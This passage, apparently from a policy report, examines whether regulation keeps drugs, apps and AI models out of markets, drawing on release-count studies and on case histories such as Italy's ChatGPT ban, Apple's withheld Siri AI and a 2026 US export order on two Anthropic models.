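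The number of apps that left may exaggerate the loss to users, because most apps in the store have very few users. But Janssen and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict which new apps will succeed, so when fewer apps enter, some future successes are lost too. They estimate that the law reduced the total benefit to users by about a third in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy.

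The study shows that a rule can drive out many digital products even if it does not require approval. It is less clear how many of them the rule kept out of Europe alone. Apps that disappeared from the store altogether were unavailable to Americans too, so comparing Europe with the United States would not reveal them. Google also removes apps that break its own policies, and if it tightened those policies at about the same time, the effect would be hard to separate from that of the law.

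### Which products leave

Companies seem most likely to withdraw products that earn little. Every drug that Büssgen and Stargardt classed as a worldwide bestseller was on sale in Germany and all five comparison countries, and they found no significant delay for bestsellers after the German law. They had only 15 bestsellers from the later period, so they could have missed a modest delay, but they would have noticed if companies had generally stopped selling bestsellers in Germany.

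The exceptions include two drugs that sold well outside Germany. Boehringer Ingelheim withdrew its diabetes drug linagliptin from Germany, the company's home country, about four months after EU approval, and Novo Nordisk withdrew a new insulin, insulin degludec. Many countries use German prices when setting their own, so a company may give up substantial German sales to avoid lower prices abroad.

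Companies also withdraw easily replaced products more often. The German committee had found no added benefit in 21 of the 22 withdrawn drugs that Staab and colleagues studied. Companies withdrew 9 of 30 drugs for diabetes and other metabolic disorders, where doctors had many alternatives, but only 2 of 38 cancer drugs and none of 16 for infections.

A drug that is no better on average can still matter to some patients. Of the 22 drugs, 15 were recommended, individually or as part of their class, in at least one clinical guideline when the committee assessed them. Some members of this research team worked for Roche, a drug company, but the guidelines came from elsewhere.

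Medical devices are a more worrying exception. According to BEUC (2025), the European consumer organisation, availability problems seem worst for devices for children and rare diseases. These devices have small markets but are often hard to replace. BEUC adds that the causes of shortages and withdrawals aren't always clear, so the regulation may not have caused all of them.

The evidence is mixed on whether small or large companies are more likely to stay out of a market. Start-ups had developed more than half of the 86 drugs that no company was developing for Japan, and 31 of the 35 companies in Svempe's survey were small or medium-sized. But so are about nine in ten medical technology companies, so the survey doesn't show that smaller companies leave more often. Large multinationals made most of the drugs withdrawn from Germany, including three from Novartis and one each from Pfizer, Sanofi,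 Bayer and GlaxoSmithKline. A large company can afford to comply, but it also has more foreign revenue to protect.

There is little sign that companies are more likely to withdraw existing products than to hold back new ones. The German law mainly covered new drugs, so its results can't settle the question. In Svempe's survey, 35% of the companies with several products had dropped an existing one, and 23% of those planning a launch had cancelled it, but the difference could easily be chance. In the Google Play study, existing apps left and fewer new ones appeared.

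A leading chatbot has high revenue and a large company behind it, so it looks more like a bestselling drug than like most of the products that left. The German exceptions suggest that its developer might still withhold it if complying in one country would reduce revenue elsewhere, for instance by forcing a change to the model used worldwide. Small AI tools with few paying users are more likely to be withdrawn, especially where buyers can easily switch to a rival.

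## Counts of AI model releases in the United States, the European Union and Britain

The drug and app studies suggest that companies mostly withhold products that earn little. For AI models, GovAI compared the arrival in the United States, the EU and Britain of 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% arrived late or not at all in the EU, and 7% in Britain. GovAI attributed most of these cases to data protection law and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any.

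### What counts as a release, a delay and a cause

GovAI used the United States as its baseline, so a release counts as delayed if Europeans got it after Americans did. The percentages combine delays with non-releases, so a model that arrived a week late counts the same as one that was never released.

A developer can also release one model in several forms. Most people use a web page or phone app, while software companies use an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to the model. Either form can be available in a place without the other, as happened in the EU for part of 2024.

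The researchers searched public sources for the most likely reason and assigned each case a primary cause. They call these attributions tentative, and public evidence on such decisions can be thin. For example, when Anthropic's Claude app reached the EU in May 2024, heise online's *Claude now also available in Europe* attributed its earlier absence to strict data protection rules but cited only "media reports".

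GovAI counts 68 cases of delay or non-release, which must be the sum of the EU and British cases. Of 375 releases, about 41 (11%) were delayed or not released in the EU and about 26 (7%) in Britain, which add up to 68 after allowing for rounding. A model affected in both places therefore counts twice. If every model affected in Britain was also affected in the EU, the 68 cases involve only about 41 releases. The share of releases affected would be 18% (68 of 375) only if no model was affected in both places.

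One decision can also add several cases to the count. If a company withheld a family of three models from both the EU and Britain for the same reason, the count would rise by six.

### Meta's releases and the top-ranked models

Meta had the highest rates of the four companies, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in Britain. If Meta made a quarter of the 375 releases, it would account for about 24 of the 41 that were late or missing in the EU, and the EU rate for the other three companies combined would be about 6%.

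Meta gave away most of its models during this period, so it lost little direct revenue by withholding them. That fits the prediction that companies will withhold free products before paid ones. But Meta also trains models on posts from Facebook and Instagram, so it is more exposed to data protection law than a company without a social network. The count can't distinguish between these explanations.

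Europeans nearly always got the best model without delay. GovAI identified the best model using the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. The top-ranked model was never delayed in Britain and was delayed once in the EU. Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, according to Verdict, and the web app reached the EU 71 days later, on 14 May (Davies, 2024, *OpenAI rival Anthropic launches chatbot Claude in Europe*). However, European developers could use the model through the API as soon as American ones could.

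Those 71 days are about 2% of the eight years in the study, or 6% of the time since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. But they are longer than most models now stay in the lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. If each of those models had reached the EU ten weeks late, more than half would have lost the lead before Europeans could use them. Europeans would have lost less capability each time, though, because the improvements from one leader to the next have become smaller.

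### Fewer delays in recent years

Delays and non-releases became rarer over time. In January–May 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that reached the EU or Britain late.

Five months without a delay is encouraging but not conclusive. At the study's average pace of about four releases a month, there would be 20 releases in that period. If each had an 11% chance of being late in the EU, there would still be about a 10% chance that all 20 arrived on time. With 40 releases, that chance would fall to 1%. The evidence is therefore stronger if the companies were releasing models faster than their eight-year average, as they probably were.

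GovAI offers two explanations for the decline. The first is that the companies began as research organisations and later became commercial ones, with experienced compliance staff and more to gain from selling everywhere. The second is that regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models, which fits the prediction that releases speed up once a regulator explains a rule.

Researchers could test these explanations against each other. If guidance from regulators was the cause, delays should have fallen soon after particular decisions, and mainly for models that raised privacy problems. If the companies instead became better at launching products, delays should also have fallen in countries where the law stayed unclear.

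The study counted no delays in early 2026, but it left out models that developers gave only to selected organisations, such as Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. Most European companies couldn't use these models, but neither could most American ones, so they aren't clear cases of delay. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. That judgment is based on a few events in 2026, including the June export directive, which came after the study period.

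### Why models came late

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases, or 82%, mainly to regulation. It attributes nine mainly to other causes, including shortages of computing capacity, missing language support and products that weren't ready. The remaining three are in neither group. Even if all twelve cases not attributed mainly to regulation were in the EU, regulation would still have been the main cause of delay or non-release for about 8% of releases there.

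Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text-only models, perhaps because a face or voice can identify a person.

Britain kept most of the EU's data protection law after Brexit, yet about 15 more releases were late or missing in the EU than in Britain. GovAI thinks this is likely because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, jurisdictions with nearly the same law can differ considerably in how often models arrive late or not at all, and the effect of the AI Act will also depend on how the AI Office enforces it. Other differences could contribute too. Companies must support more languages to serve the whole EU, and the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large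 platforms, does not apply in Britain. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* lists that act among the reasons companies most often give for late launches.

Companies also have an interest in blaming regulation, because saying that Europe's rules are unclear puts pressure on legislators, while admitting to a chip shortage or an unfinished product is only embarrassing. Regulation would still explain most of the 68 cases unless the public sources were wrong about at least 22 of the 56 they attribute to it. That is a lot of errors, but a single misleading explanation could account for several of them if it covered a whole family of models.

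GovAI also notes that regulation may not have been the only cause in these 56 cases, so relaxing the rules might not have brought every model to Europe sooner.

Markeviciute writes that the study shows data protection rules "stalling AI adoption", but the researchers counted releases and did not measure how many people or businesses used AI. A business that couldn't get one model may have used another.

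### What the count says about the AI Act

The study found no clear delays caused by the AI Act, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten of the 96 months studied, and enforcement began after the data ended. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later.

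Ten months at the average pace would include about 39 releases. At the long-run rate of 11%, about four of them would be late in the EU without any new law. If the Act had doubled that rate, eight or nine would be late, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. A large effect is less likely, because no public release was late in the second half of those ten months. The duties alone therefore don't seem to have caused widespread delays, at least while the Commission had no power to impose fines.

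### Missing companies, countries and models

Studying only two destinations makes it hard to tell a problem specific to Europe from a gradual worldwide launch. Anthropic introduced Claude in Canada, where EU law does not apply, some time after the Claude 3 models first went on sale, and Canadians had to wait for both the API and the app. Data protection may still explain why the app reached the EU late, but Anthropic was evidently adding countries one by one. British users already had the app (O'Reilly, 2024, *OpenAI rival Anthropic launches AI assistant Claude in European Union*), so a study limited to the EU and Britain would make the EU look more exceptional than it was.

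The study covers four large American companies and leaves out xAI, the French developer Mistral, Chinese developers and every start-up. A start-up without a legal department might be more likely to skip Europe, which would make the true industry-wide rate higher than 11%. But Meta's high rate may be unusual, and including more companies could lower the average.

The percentages also give a minor variant as much weight as a flagship. If companies withhold minor products first, the share of late releases will exaggerate what Europeans lost. A better measure would add up, for each day, the gap between the best model available in the United States and the best one available in the EU:

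loss = Σ (best index score in the US − best index score in the EU), summed over days

If the best American model scored three points higher on the Epoch index than any model Europeans could use, and the gap lasted 71 days, the loss would be 213 point-days. A missing model that was no better than those Europeans already had would add nothing to the total. Point-days would not capture the loss of a model that was unusually good at one task, so researchers should report both point-days and the simple count.

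Like the drug datasets, the list leaves out products that a developer abandoned before releasing them anywhere.

### A stronger test of the AI Act

A stronger study would use the method of the before-and-after drug studies. It would record when each model reached the EU and several countries without similar duties, and check whether the EU fell further behind after the AI Act changed in August 2025 or August 2026.

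Japan, Singapore and India are good candidates for comparison because none of them legally requires model providers to evaluate their models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). South Korea should be left out of the comparison group because the same paper treats it as the regional exception. Britain would also be useful because its data protection law resembles the EU's.

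Because the Act's stricter duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP, large and small models can also be compared. The figures in this table are invented.

| Share of releases late or missing | Before August 2025 | After August 2025 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models in the EU | 10% | 16% | +6 |
| Large models in comparison countries | 6% | 7% | +1 |
| Small models in the EU | 12% | 13% | +1 |
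| Small models in comparison countries | 5% | 6% | +1 |

In this example, the rate for large models rose five points more in the EU than elsewhere, while there was no such difference for small models. A new privacy ruling that affected every model would have raised the EU rate for small models too, so the stricter duties are a more likely cause. The comparison is less reliable if a ruling concerns images or audio, because large models are more likely to handle them.

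A change after August 2025 would reflect the work of complying, while a change after August 2026 would more likely reflect fear of fines or orders. The later change could also reflect uncertainty about how the AI Office will use its new powers, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) considers difficult to predict. If uncertainty is the cause, delays should shrink after the first few enforcement decisions.

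Researchers should leave out the weeks just before August 2025. Models already on the market by then had a later deadline to comply, which gave developers a reason to hurry releases. A rush would make releases look unusually fast before August 2025 and unusually slow afterwards.

The older models also provide a comparison group within Europe. If a developer adds features to an old model in the EU on time but releases its new models there late, the duties would be a better explanation than a general reluctance to serve Europeans. This assumes that the added features don't legally make the old model a new one. When the extra time runs out in 2027, researchers can also check whether developers withdraw old models rather than bring them into compliance.

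Changes to other laws could obscure the AI Act's effect on release dates. In the summer of 2026, according to Markeviciute, the European Parliament was considering the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that would make the EU's data rules easier for AI developers to follow. If privacy law became less strict just as enforcement of the AI Act began, the two effects could cancel out, and a study of release dates alone would detect neither. Analyzing models that raise privacy problems separately from those that don't would help distinguish the effects.

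The study would also need many more releases. A simple before-and-after comparison needs about 175 releases in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 11% to 22%. At four releases a month, the later period would last until 2029. Adding other developers would shorten the wait. Researchers could also analyze how long each delay lasted, rather than only whether there was one, using the hazard model that economists apply to drug launches.

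A comparison of release dates should include evidence of compliance. In August 2026 AIAL found 39 of the training data summaries that the Act requires and thought another 20 were missing, not counting models that have until 2027 to comply. If that is right, about a third of the models that should have had a summary lacked one. A low rate of delay could mean either that the rule is easy to follow or that companies aren't following it.

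The Commission may be the only body able to find models that never came out. Companies notify it when their models reach the systemic-risk threshold, and it could compare these notifications with later releases to find large models that companies trained but kept from the EU or from everyone. The comparison could also show whether the time from notification to first release anywhere grew after August 2026, which would suggest that the Act was slowing releases worldwide. The records would miss any model that a company abandoned before it reached the threshold, and a company that never planned to sell in Europe might not notify the Commission at all.

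## Case histories of AI products withheld, withdrawn and restored

Release counts show how late a model was but provide little evidence of who kept it out. For the best-known products, company statements and regulators' decisions provide some. The stated reasons are data protection law, competition law, US export controls and developers' own worries about misuse.

### Data protection law

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks in the spring of 2023. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* traces the block to a data breach, reported on 20 March, that affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the company told people too little about how it used their data. According to IRIS Merlin, a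 European legal database, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. ChatGPT can't answer without processing what people type, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy.

On 12 April, in *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante announced its terms for lifting the order. It gave OpenAI until the end of the month to explain its use of personal data, let users and non-users exercise their rights over that data, and establish a legal basis for training on it. Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* that OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) lists a new page about training data among the changes. OpenAI also added a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

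None of these changes required OpenAI to retrain the model or build a separate one for Italy, which helps explain why the service came back quickly. Even during the ban, Italians could still use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, through the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing.

The Garante issued a similar order on 30 January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had released its R1 model ten days earlier. The regulator had asked what personal data DeepSeek collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. Unlike the order against OpenAI, this one did not lead to a quick settlement, because DeepSeek disputed the regulator's authority instead of offering changes. DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order, so the company may have withdrawn it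 before the Garante acted.

But Italians could still download R1's weights, which DeepSeek had published under a permissive licence, and run the model on their own computers or through another company's service. This did little to undermine the Garante's purpose, since people who run the model themselves send DeepSeek no data. But a safety regulator worried about what the model could do would have achieved almost nothing by blocking the app. Even a recall order under the AI Act couldn't retrieve copies already on thousands of private computers.

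Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU late, although it was never formally banned there. Google opened it to American and British users on 21 March 2023 and to about 180 countries and territories on 10 May, but not to the EU. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Google's main privacy regulator in the EU, said Google had told it of plans to launch Bard that week but had not supplied an assessment of the privacy risks. Google postponed the launch and released Bard in the EU on 13 July, after giving users more information and more control over their data.

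Bard reached the EU 114 days after the United States, but only 64 days after most of the world. Even the shorter figure may overstate the effect of EU law, because Google also left out Canada, which did not get the chatbot until February 2024. The regulator's objection explains why Google missed its planned date in June, but not why it had not prepared a European launch for March or May.

The evidence that regulation caused a delay is thinner for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic opened the Claude app to the American and British public in July 2023 and to Europeans ten months later, in May 2024. The 71-day delay of Claude 3 Opus was the last part of that wait. Press reports blamed data protection law, but no regulator issued a public order like the one against ChatGPT. Anthropic was a much smaller company then and was also late to launch in Canada, so it may simply have put off the legal and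 commercial work of a European launch.

Meta made the clearest choice to keep a product out of the EU. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked it to postpone training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta agreed. The following month Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, saying that regulation there was unpredictable. It indicated that its problem was with the GDPR rather than the AI Act. It still planned to release the models in Britain, even though Britain has a law similar to the GDPR.

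Meta used its licence to withhold the image models from European developers. Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, included small text-only models that Europeans could use and larger ones that could interpret images. Meta gave no rights in the larger models to individuals living in the EU or companies with their main place of business there, but it let Europeans use products that others had built with them. An American start-up could therefore build a service on the image models and sell it in France, but a French start-up couldn't build one. European developers lost more than European consumers, and the rule that Meta blamed gave the developers' American competitors an advantage.

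Meta's explanation was consistent with more than one motive. In the same month it joined other companies in an open letter asking for clearer European data rules, and withholding the models supported its argument. The EU's data protection authorities gave clearer guidance in December 2024, in a joint opinion on AI models that Meta later described as supporting its approach. Yet Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, contained the same exclusion. All the Llama 4 models were multimodal, so European developers lost the whole generation rather than part of it. This counts against the prediction that releases speed up once a regulator explains a rule, though four months may have been too short for Meta to change its plans.

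### Competition law

Apple has twice kept AI features off European iPhones and blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The Act requires the largest platforms to give other companies free use of the same operating system functions that the platforms use themselves. Repeated infringements can double the maximum fine to 20% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*.

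The first delay concerned Apple Intelligence, a set of tools for writing, editing images and summarising notifications. Apple said in June 2024 that it would not release the tools on iPhones in Europe that year because of uncertainty about the DMA. It launched them in the United States at the end of October 2024 and brought them to EU iPhones about five months later, with the DMA unchanged.

For many Europeans, the DMA probably caused much less than five months of that delay. Apple Intelligence initially worked only in English, and Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish worldwide in the same update that brought the tools to EU iPhones. German speakers in Zurich, outside the EU, got a German version no earlier than those in Munich. The DMA mainly delayed the tools for people in the EU who were willing to use them in English.

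A lack of language support can't explain the second delay. On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant that can search a user's messages and files and act inside other apps. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple said the assistant would not come to EU iPhones and iPads with that year's new operating systems. Apple Watches in the EU would not get it either, because the watch version needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. But Apple offered it in the EU on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. Aymeric (2026) reports in *Siri AI* that the assistant already answers in French on European Macs.

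This split is unusually good evidence of why Apple withheld the assistant. The AI Act and the GDPR apply to the assistant whether it runs on a Mac or an iPhone. The DMA's duty to open up the operating system covers only systems the Commission has designated, which include those of the iPhone and iPad but not the Mac. Apple withheld the assistant only on those designated systems and on the watch, which depends on the phone. If fear of the AI Act were the reason, Apple would presumably have kept Siri AI off European Macs too.

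The Commission rejects Apple's account. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", since nothing in the DMA prohibits new products (Chan 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). Both sides can be right, because Apple made the decision but would almost certainly have released Siri AI on EU iPhones if the DMA had not required it to give rivals equal access.

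Apple and the Commission also disagree about what Apple offered. Apple said it had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could safely use the same functions. It said it had proposed to launch Siri AI while introducing this system over 18 months. Regnier called the proposal a request for an exemption of at least 18 months, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. The Commission added in its written answer that such an exemption would be illegal and might entrench Apple's position in a new market. In both accounts, Apple's own assistant would have launched first and its rivals would have received full access later.

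Apple's safety argument is harder to judge. Apple says the Commission's reading of the DMA would let any assistant read messages, make purchases and act in other apps without the user's continuing control. Greg Joswiak, an Apple executive, told the French site Numerama that an outside company could delete photos or edit files without the user's knowledge. *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, doubts this explanation because Apple is launching Siri AI on Macs, where other companies' programs already have fairly free access. Still, a new assistant with access to everything on a phone could create new risks. The DMA allows a platform to take security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, so the dispute is partly about which measures meet that test.

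Talks have not yet produced a release. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Cook, Apple's chief executive, held a video call on 30 June with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy. The iPhone's new operating system came out on 14 September without Siri AI in the EU. By early October, Bloomberg expected nothing before 2027 and possibly a much longer wait, according to Aymeric. He suggests spring 2027 as the best case, based on the five-month delay of Apple Intelligence. That earlier delay is a weak guide because it was partly due to missing languages and ended without a public agreement over access for rivals.

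Apple can wait because it doesn't sell Siri AI separately and Europeans can still buy iPhones. While it keeps the assistant off those phones, it also doesn't have to share the assistant's functions with competitors. Bloomberg reported that Apple had hoped frustrated customers would turn public opinion against the regulator. If so, the delay was partly a bargaining tactic, though Apple mentioned only privacy and security in its public statement.

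### The US export order of June 2026

A US government order caused the most abrupt withdrawal of a frontier model so far. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. That night, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

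Anthropic argued that the order's scope gave it no alternative. A customer's internet address doesn't reveal nationality, which is even harder to determine when a business builds a model into its own software, because the developer may not know which employee sent a request. Americans therefore lost the models under an order that was not aimed at them. This is an extreme case of a rule in one country changing what a developer sells everywhere.

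Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable has safeguards that block certain uses, especially in cybersecurity, and was open to the public. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to fewer users. The law firm describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

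Officials told Anthropic they had acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, though their letter gave no details. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that rival models could be made to show similar abilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not acted against. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw. But if other public models could do the same things, withdrawing only Fable and Mythos would have made the public little safer.

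Some observers suspected that the order was politically motivated. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its military contracts. The Pentagon later declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

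On 30 June, Anthropic published a notice, reproduced by Willison (2026), announcing that the department had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day. Anthropic did not say in it what had changed. The models had been unavailable for 19 days.

This is the closest any government has come to recalling a frontier model over a safety flaw, but a comparison of countries would show almost no effect because Americans and Europeans lost access at the same time. The United States has no federal licensing of AI models, and the president had signed an order relying on voluntary reviews only ten days earlier. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but says the process should be set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts.

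### Limits that developers set themselves

Most people couldn't have used Mythos 5 even without the export order, because Anthropic had released it, like the earlier Mythos Preview, only to selected partners. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access by 10 September, three months after those partners. The export order covered less than three weeks of that period, so it can't explain the whole wait. Anthropic's choice of partners must also have mattered, though US officials may have influenced that choice.

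The "EU" in the headline means a single agency, not European companies or the public. For most of those months, Europeans could use Fable 5, which has the same underlying abilities behind stronger safeguards. The loss was probably small for someone writing ordinary software, but it was larger for an agency that wanted to find weaknesses in European networks before attackers with a similar model did.

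In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that block misuse. He also postponed training of the next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay. The release pause applies in every country, so it creates no gap in access between Europe and the United States.

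Neither decision is market exit, because Anthropic was not avoiding a rule, but both would be easy to mistake for it. If a new Anthropic model is missing from Europe in early 2027, the first thing to check is whether Americans can use it. A developer might also hold a model back to avoid a government order like the one in June, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish that motive from a voluntary concern for safety.

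### The AI Act since enforcement began

No developer appears to have given the AI Act as its reason for delaying or withholding a model since the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. This is based on a search of company announcements, Commission pages, law firms' briefings and news reports, mostly in English and up to early December. Siri AI is the case most likely to be mistaken for an exception, because it was missing from EU iPhones six weeks after enforcement began. Apple released it on European Macs, which shows that the AI Act was not the obstacle.

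The lack of cases is stronger evidence about the largest developers than about small ones. Apple and Meta both publicly blamed European regulation when they withheld products, and a large developer that withheld a flagship model because of the AI Act would probably say so too. A start-up might skip Europe without announcing it, and a company in confidential talks with the AI Office might stay quiet. Four months is also a short time in which to observe a rare event.

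The search also found no fine under the Act's rules for general-purpose models and no order to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The European Commission has so far relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office questions a provider about how it assesses and reduces risks. In its enforcement guidance, the Commission calls these talks a "first tool of choice" for checking compliance. They began in 2025, and the Commission expected them to continue after August. The AI Office may also have sent formal requests for information that neither side has made public.

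A cautious start to enforcement makes developers less likely to exit for now, because they can correct problems before facing a penalty. It also gives them no examples of what the Commission will punish, but no developer has publicly blamed that uncertainty for a delay since August.

The Commission has acted more forcefully under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, than under the AI Act. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into the social network X over its Grok tool after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act against model providers, so the case doesn't show that it prefers the Digital Services Act for AI cases.

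From 2 December 2026, the amended AI Act bans systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. If a company withdraws such a system from Europe, the law has had its intended effect, so a count of missing products should list that withdrawal separately. The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment until December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028.

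### Deciders, rules and durations

Developers made most of the decisions in these cases, including those behind the longest delays. Government orders caused and later ended two interruptions, each of which lasted four weeks or less. These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so the proportions don't show how common each cause is. Only the Llama models and, so far, Siri AI clearly fit the definition of market exit.

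| Product and place | Who decided | Rule or reason given | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Regulator | Data protection | 4 weeks, 2023 | OpenAI met the regulator's terms |
| Bard, EU | Google, after a regulator's objection | Data protection | 16 weeks, 2023 | Google added information and controls |
| Claude app, EU | Anthropic | Data protection, according to press reports | 10 months, 2023–24 | Anthropic launched the app |
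| Multimodal Llama models, EU developers | Meta | Unpredictable regulation, mainly data protection | From September 2024, with no end date in the licence | No known change to the licence |
| DeepSeek app, Italy | Regulator, possibly after the company withdrew it | Data protection | From January 2025 | No known settlement |
| Apple Intelligence, EU iPhones | Apple | Competition law | 5 months, 2024–25 | Apple released it under the same law |
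| Siri AI, EU iPhones and iPads | Apple | Competition law | From September 2026, with no release expected before 2027 | Not resolved |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide | US government for foreigners, Anthropic for everyone else | Export controls | 19 days, 2026 | The government lifted the order |
| Mythos 5, EU cybersecurity agency | Anthropic | Risk of misuse | About 3 months, 2026 | The agency received access |
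| New Anthropic frontier models, worldwide | Anthropic | Risk of misuse | From November 2026 | Pause continues until filters improve |

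## Threats to leave a market and what companies then did

Developers and their allies have repeatedly warned that AI safety laws would drive models out of a market, but no developer appears to have withheld a model because of such a law. The warnings may reflect lobbying as well as actual launch plans, and the two are hard to separate.

### What a threat reveals

A threat to leave a market is informative only if companies that intend to stay rarely make one. But they have good reason to, because a threat has little downside and may win a softer rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of companies facing a new rule would really leave, and 90% of those announce it beforehand. If 60% of the companies that would stay make the same threat, only about 7% of threats are genuine. If only 10% of them do, the share rises to 32%.

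A threat to leave a market is more credible from a company that has already withdrawn part of its service, because it has shown that it will accept some loss. Exit is also more plausible when a rule costs one company more than its rivals, because that company can't raise its prices to cover the cost without losing customers to them.

An executive's statement that "we will withdraw this product" is specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike a trade association's warning that "companies may leave." A threat to move offices or research elsewhere is not a threat to withdraw the product, since residents can keep using it.

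### The record

The news and drug price disputes in this table don't concern safety rules, but they include threats that companies carried out.

| Who warned, where and when | Objection | What the government did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Australia, January 2021 | Paying publishers for news | Amended the bill and passed it | Kept its search engine and signed deals |
| Facebook, Australia, February 2021 | Paying publishers for news | Amended the bill and passed it | Blocked news briefly, then signed deals |
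| OpenAI, EU, May 2023 | Possible "high-risk" status for its models | Wrote separate duties for general-purpose models | Stayed |
| Meta, Canada, June 2023 | Paying publishers for news | Kept the law | Blocked news from August 2023 |
| Google, Canada, June 2023 | Paying publishers for news | Agreed on a fixed annual payment | Kept news in search results |
| Opponents of SB 1047, California, August 2024 | Liability, untested standards, shutdown duty | Amended the bill, then vetoed it | Never had to choose |
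| OpenAI, California, August 2025 | Duplicate duties under SB 53, burden on small developers | Narrowed the bill and passed it | No known limits on its models |
| Industry groups, New York, 2025 | Broad duties on model developers | Scaled the RAISE Act back | Law not yet in force |
| Drug companies, Britain, 2025 | Low prices for new drugs | Agreed to pay more | Cancelled or paused some investments |

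### News in Australia and Canada

Google's threat in Australia was unusually explicit. On 22 January 2021, its managing director there, Mel Silva, told a Senate committee that the proposed News Media Bargaining Code would leave the company "no real choice but to stop making Google search available in Australia". Gizmodo Australia also quotes her as saying, "It's not a threat, it's a reality". Yet she had opened by telling the senators that Google was committed to a workable code (Silva, 2021, *Mel Silva's opening statement to the Senate Economics Committee Inquiry*).

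Facebook went further and briefly blocked news on its platform in the country. On 23 February the government announced amendments to the code. Liberal Party NSW's *Additional amendments to News Media And Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2021) describes them as clarifying the code for platforms and publishers. Parliament passed the law on 25 February. The law's bargaining duties apply only to platforms that the Treasurer designates, and the amendments required the Treasurer to consider any deals a platform had already made.

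Google kept its search engine in Australia. PYMNTS reports that within about a year, the two companies had signed more than 30 deals with publishers. The government also got much of what it wanted without the Treasurer designating either company. The ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, considers that the threat of designation had the intended effect.

Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in June 2023. Meta and Google both said they would remove news. Meta began blocking it on Facebook and Instagram in August and kept blocking it when the law took effect in December. Google reached an agreement with the government in November to pay publishers C$100 million a year and kept showing news.

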